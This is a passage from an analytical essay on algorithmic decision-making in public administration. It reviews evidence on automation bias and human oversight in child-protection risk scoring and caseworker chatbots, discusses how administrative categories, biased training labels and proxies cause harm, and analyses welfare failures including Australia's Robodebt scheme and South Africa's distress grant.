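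A later experiment with Dutch civil servants found neither bias. It took place soon after the national scandal over childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

Selective adherence could lead to discrimination even if a program's errors fell evenly on everyone. Suppose a program wrongly flags 100 claimants from a minority and 100 from the majority, and officials clear 30 of the minority claimants and 60 of the majority claimants. Then 70 people from the minority remain wrongly flagged, compared with 40 from the majority.

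Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed street-level bureaucrats who used algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence on this point, since people may not notice when they defer.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Human review appeals to lawmakers because it lets an agency adopt an AI tool while keeping an official formally in charge. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

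Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people cannot do the checking the policies assign to them. The policies therefore legitimise faulty tools, Green argues, because an agency can answer every objection to a tool by pointing to the official who reviews its results. On this view, a rule that requires oversight can be worse than no rule, because without it the agency would have had to defend the tool itself. The rule also lets agencies and vendors blame the reviewing official for the harm a tool causes.

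Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The charge that review rules legitimise bad tools depends on the claim that people can't oversee them. If officials do catch errors in some settings, a rule that requires review there gives claimants real protection. Green's proposal applies whether or not they do, since it calls for evidence about each setting. Researchers have gathered some of that evidence in child protection by running randomised trials and reading transcripts of staff at work.

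### Caseworkers who explained the score away

Each year American authorities receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect involving more than seven million children. Staff decide which reports, called referrals, to "screen in" for investigation and which to screen out. A missed case can end in a child's death, while a needless investigation frightens and stigmatises a family. Many counties now give staff a risk score to help them decide.

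*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. The county had randomly chosen some teams to see a score from 1 to 20. A statistical model calculated the score from 460 variables in administrative records to predict whether the child would enter out-of-home care within two years. The chance was 35% at a score of 20 and under 5% at scores below 9. Teams chosen to see the score opened it only after they had read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view.

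Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its own view. Teams said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range useless because they had to make a yes-or-no decision, and a score of 12 didn't favor either answer.

When a score contradicted caseworkers' judgement, they looked for flaws in the score, saying that it gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, or that it ignored the circumstances of the case. The last complaint was accurate, since the model used nothing from the current report. Other explanations were guesses. One caseworker attributed a low score to a family history that contained only a drink-driving charge, but the model had no data on parents' criminal records. Across the scored referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision. They identified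 only two referrals in which a high score changed a team's mind, both times in favour of looking into the case.

This is close to the opposite of automation bias. Whether it is good oversight is unclear, because the study did not follow the children and so cannot show whether a team was right to screen out a referral with a score of 19. There was a slight sign of the imbalance between complying with the tool and departing from it, as one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". The evidence comes from one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The order of events may also have mattered, since people who have already agreed on an answer have a reason to defend it.

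### Trials that followed the children

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that access to the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

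The supervisors therefore responded to the score where it signalled the most danger, a pattern that would not appear if they had always followed the score or always ignored it. The fall in later reports suggests that children were safer, though some of the fall could have occurred because more children no longer lived in the homes that people had been reporting. Taking a child from its parents is also a grave step, so more placements are an improvement only if the right children were placed.

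An earlier randomised trial by Grimon and Mills found that giving staff access to a score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries and narrowed racial disparities in contact with the agency. The results suggested that the score let staff concentrate on other parts of the allegation. If so, the staff added information that was not in the model.

The effects can be small or short-lived. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western county whose computer system could display the risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared morning and afternoon decisions using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With the score available, staff investigated fewer low-risk referrals and assigned more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive track. Decisions about higher-risk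 referrals did not change, and the effects shrank over time. Haim and Vaithianathan think that office routines and staff discretion limited the tool's influence.

### A default that needed a signature to reverse

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has a procedure that makes it harder for call screeners to depart from a high-risk notice than to follow it. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 for suspected neglect. If the score is above 17 and a child on the referral is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of the number, and the referral goes to investigation by default. A screener needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out. The system also shows a low-risk notice, which screeners can override without approval.

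*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares referrals before and after screeners began using the tool. Two of its three authors helped develop the tool, which is a reason to look closely at the method. Beforehand, screeners sent referrals involving black children to investigation 10.9 percentage points more often than referrals involving white children. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. Among referrals with the same score and similar circumstances, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by about half.

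Most of the effect came from the highest-risk referrals, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. The gap across all referrals partly reopened in later years, but the reduction in the high-risk group lasted. This suggests that the default had more effect than the number on the screen. Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimate that the racial gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or roughly half. That estimate is less certain, and in the version with a control group it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

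These results complicate the case against making it harder for screeners to override the score. Requiring a signature discourages a screener who has spotted a mistake, but it also restrains one who treats black families more harshly or gives white families the benefit of the doubt. Which effect matters more depends on whether the score or the screener is more often right. In Allegheny the tool seems to have helped. Cases in which staff screened out a referral and a child entered foster care within six months became 22% less common for white children and 11% less common for black children. Investigations that substantiated nothing became 18% less common for both groups. But the child protection system itself decides which children enter foster care, so placement is an imperfect measure of the danger a child was in.

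Staff did not treat the default as an order, either. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that in the tool's early period only 63% of the "mandatory" referrals they studied went to investigation. Supervisors had agreed to release the other 37%. Staff therefore used the override often, though this rate doesn't show whether their decisions were good.

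### Who followed the score, and what happened when it was wrong

The score influenced experienced screeners somewhat less than newer ones. Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 28,736 Allegheny referrals, comparing senior screeners, who had done the job before the tool was introduced, with junior screeners, who started afterwards. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a junior one. Between the lowest and highest scores, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points with senior screeners and 21 with junior ones.

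Temporary staff followed the score no more closely than senior staff did, although many had much less experience. This casts doubt on the idea that people who learned the work without a score trust their own judgement more, and so on the prediction that offices will lose some of their capacity for oversight as those people retire. Supervisors also gave some complex cases to senior screeners, and the data may not capture all of that complexity. The study measured only agreement with the score, so it does not show whose decisions were better.

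A software fault provided a more direct test of oversight. Until February 2019, the system miscalculated some of the model's inputs, often reading them as zero, so many families received the wrong score. Nobody knew about the fault at the time, but screeners could look up the correct records in the county's databases. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who first studied the fault, found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

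Cheng and Chouldechova then showed that screeners corrected mostly for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was too low, a referral was about 12 percentage points more likely to go to investigation than a similar referral for which the same score was correct. When the displayed score was too high, it was only about 4 points less likely. Senior screeners compensated no better than junior ones. Screeners could have produced some of this pattern without realising that a score was wrong, by reading the file and weighing it alongside the score.

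The lopsidedness makes sense in child protection, where staff fear missing a child in danger more than making a needless visit. In a benefits office it could harm claimants. If officials readily correct a fraud score that looks too low but rarely correct one that is too high, their oversight will protect the budget and do little for a wrongly suspected claimant like the woman with the funeral bill.

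### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Child protection staff see a score as a number and can read the accompanying file themselves, whereas a language model gives officials an answer in fluent prose, sometimes about a rule they don't know well.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion for every question. The researchers had set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%.

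Caseworkers on their own answered 49% of the questions correctly. With the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, they answered 76% correctly. With the worst, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, they still improved to 57%. Although the chatbots improved accuracy on average, their wrong suggestions did harm, as the table shows for the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw one. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how often a chatbot would have to be right before caseworkers did better with it than without it.

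| Question difficulty | Accuracy with no advice | With correct advice | With wrong advice | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Wrong advice could do little harm on hard questions, because most caseworkers would have got them wrong anyway. On easy questions, it turned most of the answers that would have been right into wrong ones. The break-even figure of 81% is based on only four questions, but the reasoning behind it applies generally. The more an official already knows, the more accurate the machine has to be before its advice helps.

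The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad. The correlation between their chatbot's actual accuracy and how accurate they thought it was was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality, so they also rejected good advice. On hard questions, they scored only 65% even when the chatbot was always right.

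The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so they could check the chatbot's advice only against memory. In a real office, they could open the manual if they had time. Gosciak and colleagues suggest having chatbots quote the policy word for word, which would give staff something to check. They also report that 37% of participants failed an attention test, and they think this inattention may resemble ordinary working conditions.

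### Drafts that staff rewrote

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a language model for a narrower task. When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefit after leaving a job, an official called an adjudicator often has to send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. The model suggested topics and drafted the questions, and the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to them.

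Eight adjudicators wrote 788 drafts on old claims, working with the model one week and without it the next. Six reviewers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which had involved the model, and showed no clear preference. Average drafting time fell by four seconds, which was not statistically significant. All eight adjudicators still called the model useful, and half thought it saved time, so an office that relied on a staff survey would have misjudged the model.

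These adjudicators did oversee the machine. All eight said that it was important to edit its drafts, and on complex claims the editing used up the time that the model had saved. Because genuine review takes time, an office that expects automation to save staff time may be counting on officials not to do it.

The model performed better than this result suggests. In 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred its unedited questions 54% of the time and the questions the office had originally sent 31% of the time. But adjudicators working without the model during the trial also wrote better questions than the originals. They had no backlog and may have taken more care because researchers were watching. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool would help more in a rushed office full of new staff. Two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed wrote better questions with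 it. Two people are slim evidence, but help of this kind would make decisions depend less on who handles the claim.

### Time, separate information, authority and feedback

Officials in these studies did more than rubber-stamp the machine's output. The prediction that human oversight would be hollow does not hold as a general rule, but it describes the chatbot experiment fairly well, and differences between the settings help explain why.

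Officials need time to check a machine's recommendations. The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral, and several people discussed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on a machine. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithmic decision support, adds that reducing people's mental load reduces automation bias. If an office buys software to give each official three times as many cases, its officials are likely to check the output less than they did in the trial.

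Officials also need information that does not come from the machine. Allegheny's screeners could read the records that the faulty software had misread, while the food-assistance caseworkers had only the suggestion and their memory. Language-model agents could deprive officials of this information in a new way. If an agent reads the woman's letter and bank statement and gives the official a half-page summary, the official checks the agent's conclusion against the agent's own summary. If that summary leaves out the undertaker's bill, the refusal will look correct.

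Officials have authority over the machine's result only if they can override it in practice. The assessors in Australian aged care lost their override altogether, but an override can also be too burdensome to use. An office could even out the burden by asking for written reasons when officials depart from the machine's result and in a random sample of cases where they accept it. *Computer Says No* offers some support for this, reporting that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information. Accountability for departures alone would push staff towards accepting the machine's result.

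Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy were less prone to it than the general public. It attributes the difference to training in decision-making and in AI, although people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways. It also warns that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so a course that teaches officials to distrust the machine could also make them reject its good results.

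Feedback is the condition that offices most often neglect. Allegheny's screeners never learned what happened to the families they had screened in or out, so they had little chance to discover their own errors or the score's. An office can provide feedback by slipping old cases with known answers into officials' work and counting both the errors they catch and the correct results they wrongly change. Wrong refusals are harder to find, because a claimant who gives up leaves no record of the mistake. The office would have to send a sample of refused claims to a second official, who decides them again without seeing the program's answer.

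## How do administrative categories cause harm when a model applies them?

A second official who decides the woman's claim afresh must still apply the €6,000 savings limit. Even if the limit is a poor measure of need, that official will refuse her too, and the office will count the refusal as correct. The prediction of categorization harm covers such cases, where an office's categories hurt people even when it applies them as intended. Scholars had described how this happens before offices began fitting models to data, and their examples help show what a model changes.

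### People who fit no class

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, describe two laws that South Africa's apartheid government passed in 1950. One required officials to assign every person to a racial group, and the other used racial groups to determine where people could live. The same child could be classified differently under each law, because the first generally put a child of mixed parents in whichever parent's group had fewer privileges, while the second put children in their father's group so that they could live with him. Even if officials made no mistakes, the son of an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area, receive an identity card at sixteen that classed him as African, and have to leave his parents.

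Bowker and Star use "torque" for the twisting of a person's life when their classification conflicts with their biography. For example, Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, had a white mother and a father who was "coloured", the official term for people of mixed race. He crossed the racial lines five times as he married and moved house.

The government designed apartheid to oppress people, so we can't use the case to judge how often ordinary categories do harm. A benefits office is more likely to offer people who don't fit its categories an "other" box, or to push them into a false answer. In a later article, Star and Bowker define residual categories as those that a classification system cannot formally represent. A man who minds his neighbour's children in return for meals is neither employed nor out of work in the usual sense, and a form with only those two answers will record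 something false about him. Lenders have a similar problem with people whose credit files contain too little information to score.

Bowker and Star also distinguish Aristotelian categories, which have fixed conditions for membership, from prototypical ones, which depend on resemblance to a typical example. South African law required fixed conditions, but police officers and tram drivers classified people largely by appearance. A rule-based system uses Aristotelian categories, while a risk score is closer to the tram drivers' judgement because it is based on how closely a claimant resembles earlier ones. A claimant can therefore meet every legal condition for a benefit and still get a high risk score for resembling people whose claims were wrong.

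### What the file leaves out

A neighbour or a local clerk would know much of what a file omits. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott illustrates the danger of such omissions with a history of forestry. Late in the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to record a forest as the volume of timber it would yield. Their tables left out the leaves, bark and fruit that villagers used as fodder, medicine and food. They then planted new forests to suit the tables, often with a single species in straight rows.

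The first crop grew so well that foresters in many other countries copied the method. But that crop depended on soil the old mixed forest had built up. Where foresters kept planting pure spruce, output fell by 20 to 30% within two or three generations of trees. A crop could take eighty years to mature, so the method looked like a success for most of a century.

The harm came from what the foresters left out of their timber figures, and from remaking the forest to match those figures. Scott argues that states treat people in a similar way. In official statistics, a person is either "gainfully employed" or not, however irregular their work, and officials then treat everyone in the category as if they were the same.

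Scott adds that an error in a document can have more power than an unreported truth. Bowker and Star retell an example from Natal. The printers of a man's identity passbook had left out pages 33 to 48, and he was fined for removing them, then jailed because he couldn't pay. His prison record kept him from finding work, and he had to appeal as far as the Supreme Court to clear his name.

Cordella and Gualdi studied how Peru's welfare-targeting system, SISFOH, records household poverty as data and then sorts households into classes that help determine who is eligible. According to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, they conclude that AI can change how a government defines a social problem, as well as how efficiently it delivers a policy.

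### Unlike things on one scale

The savings limit counts €1,500 owed to an undertaker the same as €1,500 set aside for a holiday. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, call this commensuration, the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. They analyse it as a form of power because whoever sets the metric decides how much one thing is worth relative to another.

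The VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire that St. Louis has used to rank homeless households, converts many different circumstances into points at fixed rates. In one Canadian edition, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), the interviewer adds up a person's emergency-room visits, ambulance rides, hospital stays, crisis-line calls, dealings with the police and stays in jail over six months. A total of four or more earns one point. Talking to a police officer after witnessing a crime counts as much as a hospital admission, and forty contacts earn the same one point as four. An earlier edition, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2015), gives one point for being 60 or older.

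A single point can decide whether someone is eligible for housing. Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) report that a score of 8 or higher made people eligible for permanent supportive housing, and that communities appeared to follow the scoring guidelines. Someone with a score of 7 and three recent contacts could become eligible by talking to the police once more.

There are too few homes, so somebody has to compare people and choose who gets one. A points table at least lets the public see how much each circumstance counts relative to the others, and object. The weights in a risk score also set how much each factor counts, but the score can treat a large withdrawal and a house move as nearly equal grounds for suspicion without anyone having decided that they are.

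### People who change with their label

Classifying people can also change them. In his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect. When people learn how experts classify them, they may see themselves differently and change their behavior, and the experts then have to revise the class. Hacking's main example is multiple personality. When a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities had become an expected symptom.

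In Hacking's bureaucratic example, officials in many countries pick out young schoolchildren with developmental problems and assign them to special services. The criteria are meant to detect conditions such as autism, but they also help define what counts as autistic. Hacking stresses that these services do good, so a looping effect is not always harmful.

Marichal asks in *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem* whether algorithms will train people to classify themselves in the way the models require. That seems more likely with a published points table than with a secret fraud score.

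### A world made of records

Ali Alkhatib builds on Scott and on Bowker and Star in *To Live in their Utopia* (2021). A model can explain patterns in its data only by other things in the data. In a follow-up post, *Utopia and Loose Threads*, Alkhatib imagines using a model to explain why one person has $8 and the neighbours have $250,000. If the data contain nothing about slavery, the model will attribute the difference to something like a ZIP code. An office that relies on the model then acts as though this simplified world were the real one, and people whose lives don't fit have to adapt or suffer. Trans people, for example, in effect have to give up part of who they are when a model ignores transgender identity.

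Alkhatib argues that institutions correct such delusions when people are free to leave, but a benefits claimant usually has nowhere else to go. The argument is theoretical and includes no measure of how far any model departs from reality. Alkhatib also sometimes attributes to the model a power that belongs to the office. Scott is more careful about this. He compares official records to maps and writes that the power to transform a place lies with the people who use the map.

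### Records of where officials looked

A model can also inherit a category through its training label, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. A benefits office wants to predict which claims are wrong, but its records identify only the wrong claims that investigators found.

Imagine an office with two groups of 1,000 claimants, perhaps from two districts. Each group has 50 wrong claims. Investigators checked a random 40% of the first group and a random 10% of the second, and found every error in the claims they checked.

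| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 50 | 50 |
| Claims investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Errors found | 20 | 5 |
| Correct claims investigated | 380 | 95 |
| Errors found, as a share of all claimants | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors found, as a share of claims investigated | 5% | 5% |

Suppose the office trains a model on all 2,000 records and treats everyone without a recorded error as correct. The model will rate the first group four times as risky, although the groups are equally honest. Testing it on more of the office's records won't reveal the problem, because those records have the same gap.

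The model's results can then shape the next set of records. If the office has 500 checks the following year and divides them in proportion to the scores, 400 go to the first group again and the new records seem to confirm the model. If it uses all 500 on the first group, which has the higher scores, investigators will find about 25 errors there and none in the second group, whose members will look honest because no one checked them. Unlike Hacking's loop, this one doesn't require any claimant to change.

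The office can repair the model by training it only on claims that investigators checked. The error rate among those claims is 5% in both groups, so the model would rate the groups equally. This works because the investigators chose claims at random within each group. If they had followed hunches, the checked claims would not represent the rest, and the office would need a new random sample.

Officials made the uneven checks, so the first group would have fared badly even without a model. But a model can spread one team's habit to every office that uses it. Better data would correct this sorting error, so it is weaker evidence for the prediction of categorization harm than the case of the boy whom officials had sorted correctly but who still had to leave home at sixteen.

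Even with better sampling, a label such as "wrong claim" might cover cases as different as fraud, a late form and an overpayment that the office caused. Bowker and Star imagine two clerks entering data into a medical database, one who regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out, and one who regards it as routine medicine and includes it. Someone who later compiles statistics from the database may never learn that the clerks disagreed. A model trained on the database would learn a mixture of their views.

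### Rebuilding a forbidden category

Some immigration authorities have openly used nationality as a screening factor. An office may delete the nationality field to avoid this, but other facts can act as proxies for it.

Suppose 1,000 of an office's 10,000 claimants come from abroad. Three facts, such as renting in a certain district, sending money overseas and having a short work history, each apply to 60% of them and 15% of everyone else. If the facts are independent within each group, all three apply to 216 of the people from abroad (1,000 × 0.6³) and about 30 of the others (9,000 × 0.15³). Someone with all three is therefore 88% likely to come from abroad, even though no single fact makes this more than 31% likely.

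If investigators have checked foreigners more often, facts related to nationality will correlate with errors in the records, and the fitted model will give those facts weight. The model doesn't have to infer where anyone comes from, and this may happen even if nobody in the office knows that the facts are related to nationality.

### Can an office do without categories?

Bowker and Star accept that every administration has to classify people. They say that every category favours one point of view and silences another, which they call "not bad, but dangerous". Treating each case as unique would again let officials decide claims by whether they like the claimant.

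People can also be harmed when the state has no record of them. Scott grants that a state needs to know its people before it can vaccinate them all. His essay in an online debate, Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), explains that local names work for people who know the place, but a stranger who must identify people in many places needs official ones. In one reply, Cato Unbound's *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), Donald Boudreaux argued that standard names lose local knowledge but help many more people to coordinate. In another reply in Cato Unbound (2010), Brad DeLong described tenants under the emperor Justinian whose landlord had them beaten when they displeased him. The state knew too little about the countryside to protect them. However, the landlord also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, so better records might not have helped.

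A model's categories are also easier to audit than a clerk's. An office can score the same files twice, changing only the district, and see which scores change. The same test wouldn't work on a clerk, who would remember the files. In the invented office, investigators could check 500 randomly chosen people from each group. They would find about 25 errors in each, and the fourfold difference would disappear. Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias before abandoning it.

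Auditors who test a model by changing one field learn nothing about other fields that may act as proxies for it, and they can't compare foreigners with citizens if the office has deleted nationality. An audit also can't settle whether a savings limit is a fair measure of need. Alkhatib argues that even a carefully debiased system will drift from reality if the people it misjudges have no power to object.

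### Does reading the letter help?

A language model can use details that a form leaves out, such as the mention of the undertaker in the woman's covering letter, or a sentence from the man who minds children explaining his arrangement. This should reduce the harm that Scott described, at least for people who know what to mention and can write it down.

An office that lets an applicant explain her situation in a letter instead of a form still has to pay or refuse. If the law sets a limit of €6,000, an AI agent may understand her letter perfectly and still have to refuse. If the law allows payment for "exceptional hardship", the agent has to decide what falls into that category, and it may do so without a written definition. With a form that has no box for debts, she can at least see that the office ignores them. After sending a letter, she can't tell whether the funeral or the months of nursing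 she described affected the result, or whether her spelling did. Her name and dialect may also act as proxies for traits she didn't mention.

The St. Louis rankings give some support to this worry, since living in a car predicted opposite results from one run to the next. A stronger model might be consistent, but it could still be applying a category that nobody had chosen.

So free text can reduce the harm or hide the category, depending on what the office asks the model to do. The office could reduce the harm by having the agent extract facts without deciding the claim. The agent would list savings of €6,300 and a funeral bill of €1,500 due next week, and the woman would check the list. A published rule that subtracts funeral costs from savings would then decide her claim, and she could see which facts affected the decision. The agent could also list any facts the rule doesn't cover, so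 the office would have a record of the people its categories miss.

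## What do welfare algorithms show?

The best-documented failures in automated welfare involve much simpler software than an AI agent that reads letters. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a division simple enough to do on paper. South Africa checked applicants against bank records. The Dutch tax office used a statistical model to choose whom to investigate, and Amsterdam tried to build a fairer one. In each case, the policy, the software or the people running it could have caused the harm to claimants. Asking what careful officials would have done with the same file helps to separate these causes.

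### Robodebt's averaging error

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the earnings recipients had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. The law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but an employer's figure often covered a whole financial year. The department's system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights it covered, a method known as income averaging.

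Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly reporting no income. Under a simplified version of the rules, a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
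|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Overpayment on actual income | No benefit paid | A$0 |
| Overpayment on averaged income | No benefit paid | A$425 |

Although he owes nothing, averaging makes it look as if he was overpaid by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 in each fortnight on benefit, or A$5,525 over 13 fortnights. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the demand would be A$6,077.50.

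Averaging would have done no harm to someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. It would also have done no harm here if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because the system would then have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight worked and nothing to the rest. But employers only had to give the financial year. The method therefore failed people who moved in and out of work, even though, as Austaxpolicy points out, Parliament had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs.

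### What the department stopped doing

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department had matched the same records for years before the scheme, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

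Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by making recipients show that they did not owe the money. Sometimes this concerned work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and the department treated a failure to respond as grounds for averaging a person's income.

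Replying truthfully could also lead to a debt. The letter asked people to confirm their employer and earnings for the period, and many did so because the annual total was right. Nobody warned them that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. By then it was sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

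### Why it lasted four years

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. Members of the appeals tribunal later set aside some debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging income in others. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant decisions.

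In August 2018, a law firm advised in a draft that the method was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging, after the Solicitor-General advised against it and two recipients went to court.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation of the scheme in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four people the royal commission had referred to it.

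According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them and later refunded it. It also paid A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. Documents that the royal commission made public then supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

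The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, and the court approved it in June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for costs. The government did not admit liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. People the government took money from can choose a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*), almost 13 years after the scheme began. The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

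### Was the software at fault?

The main error was in the policy, which was unlawful. The system would have produced the A$5,525 debt in the example when working as designed. In 2015 the department also ran a version of the scheme in which staff did the work by hand, and they too relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt when a recipient didn't respond. The software also had faults, though they didn't cause the debt in the example. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

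Automation still increased the number of people the scheme hurt. The department planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, far more than its officers could have investigated by the old method. Most of the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. A careful official with the man's file would have asked when he had worked. Officials had asked that question for years, so by dropping it the automated scheme did worse than they had done in practice.

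iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", since it could do nothing outside its coded rules. That fits the prediction of rigidity, with one qualification. Merton's officials applied valid rules to cases the rule-makers hadn't foreseen, whereas averaging was never a valid rule for proving a debt. A more flexible program that let some people off would have been less cruel but still unlawful.

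### A bank deposit treated as income

South Africa's government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to help people with no income and no other grant during the pandemic. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, which is little more than half the official food poverty line. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes how the system works in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Software checks an applicant's bank account and government databases for signs of income. Regulations passed in April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases made the software's decision final.

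By law, eligibility depends on whether a person has an income, but the software could count any deposit as income, such as R600 a woman's brother might send her to buy food for their mother. An official who saw her bank statement could ask about the deposit, but the system had no such step. People also had to appeal online, so someone without a phone or a connection would have trouble both applying and appealing.

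The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, out of a target group that the government estimated at 18.3 million. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process. Some of the 10.4 million people who lost the grant presumably had an income by then and were correctly refused. But the High Court accepted in January 2025 that the process had unfairly denied help to millions of people legally entitled to it. It declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

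The checks described in the article need no learned model, despite its title. They are closer to Robodebt, because officials in both countries replaced the fact named in the law with a number they already had. The fault again lies mainly in the rule. It is harder to say what human officials would have done, because the grant was digital from the start and South Africa would have needed an enormous staff to interview millions of applicants in a pandemic. A fairer comparison might be the same software with a different rule, under which applicants would be asked about a deposit before anyone refused them the grant.

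### The Dutch model and the Dutch repayment rule

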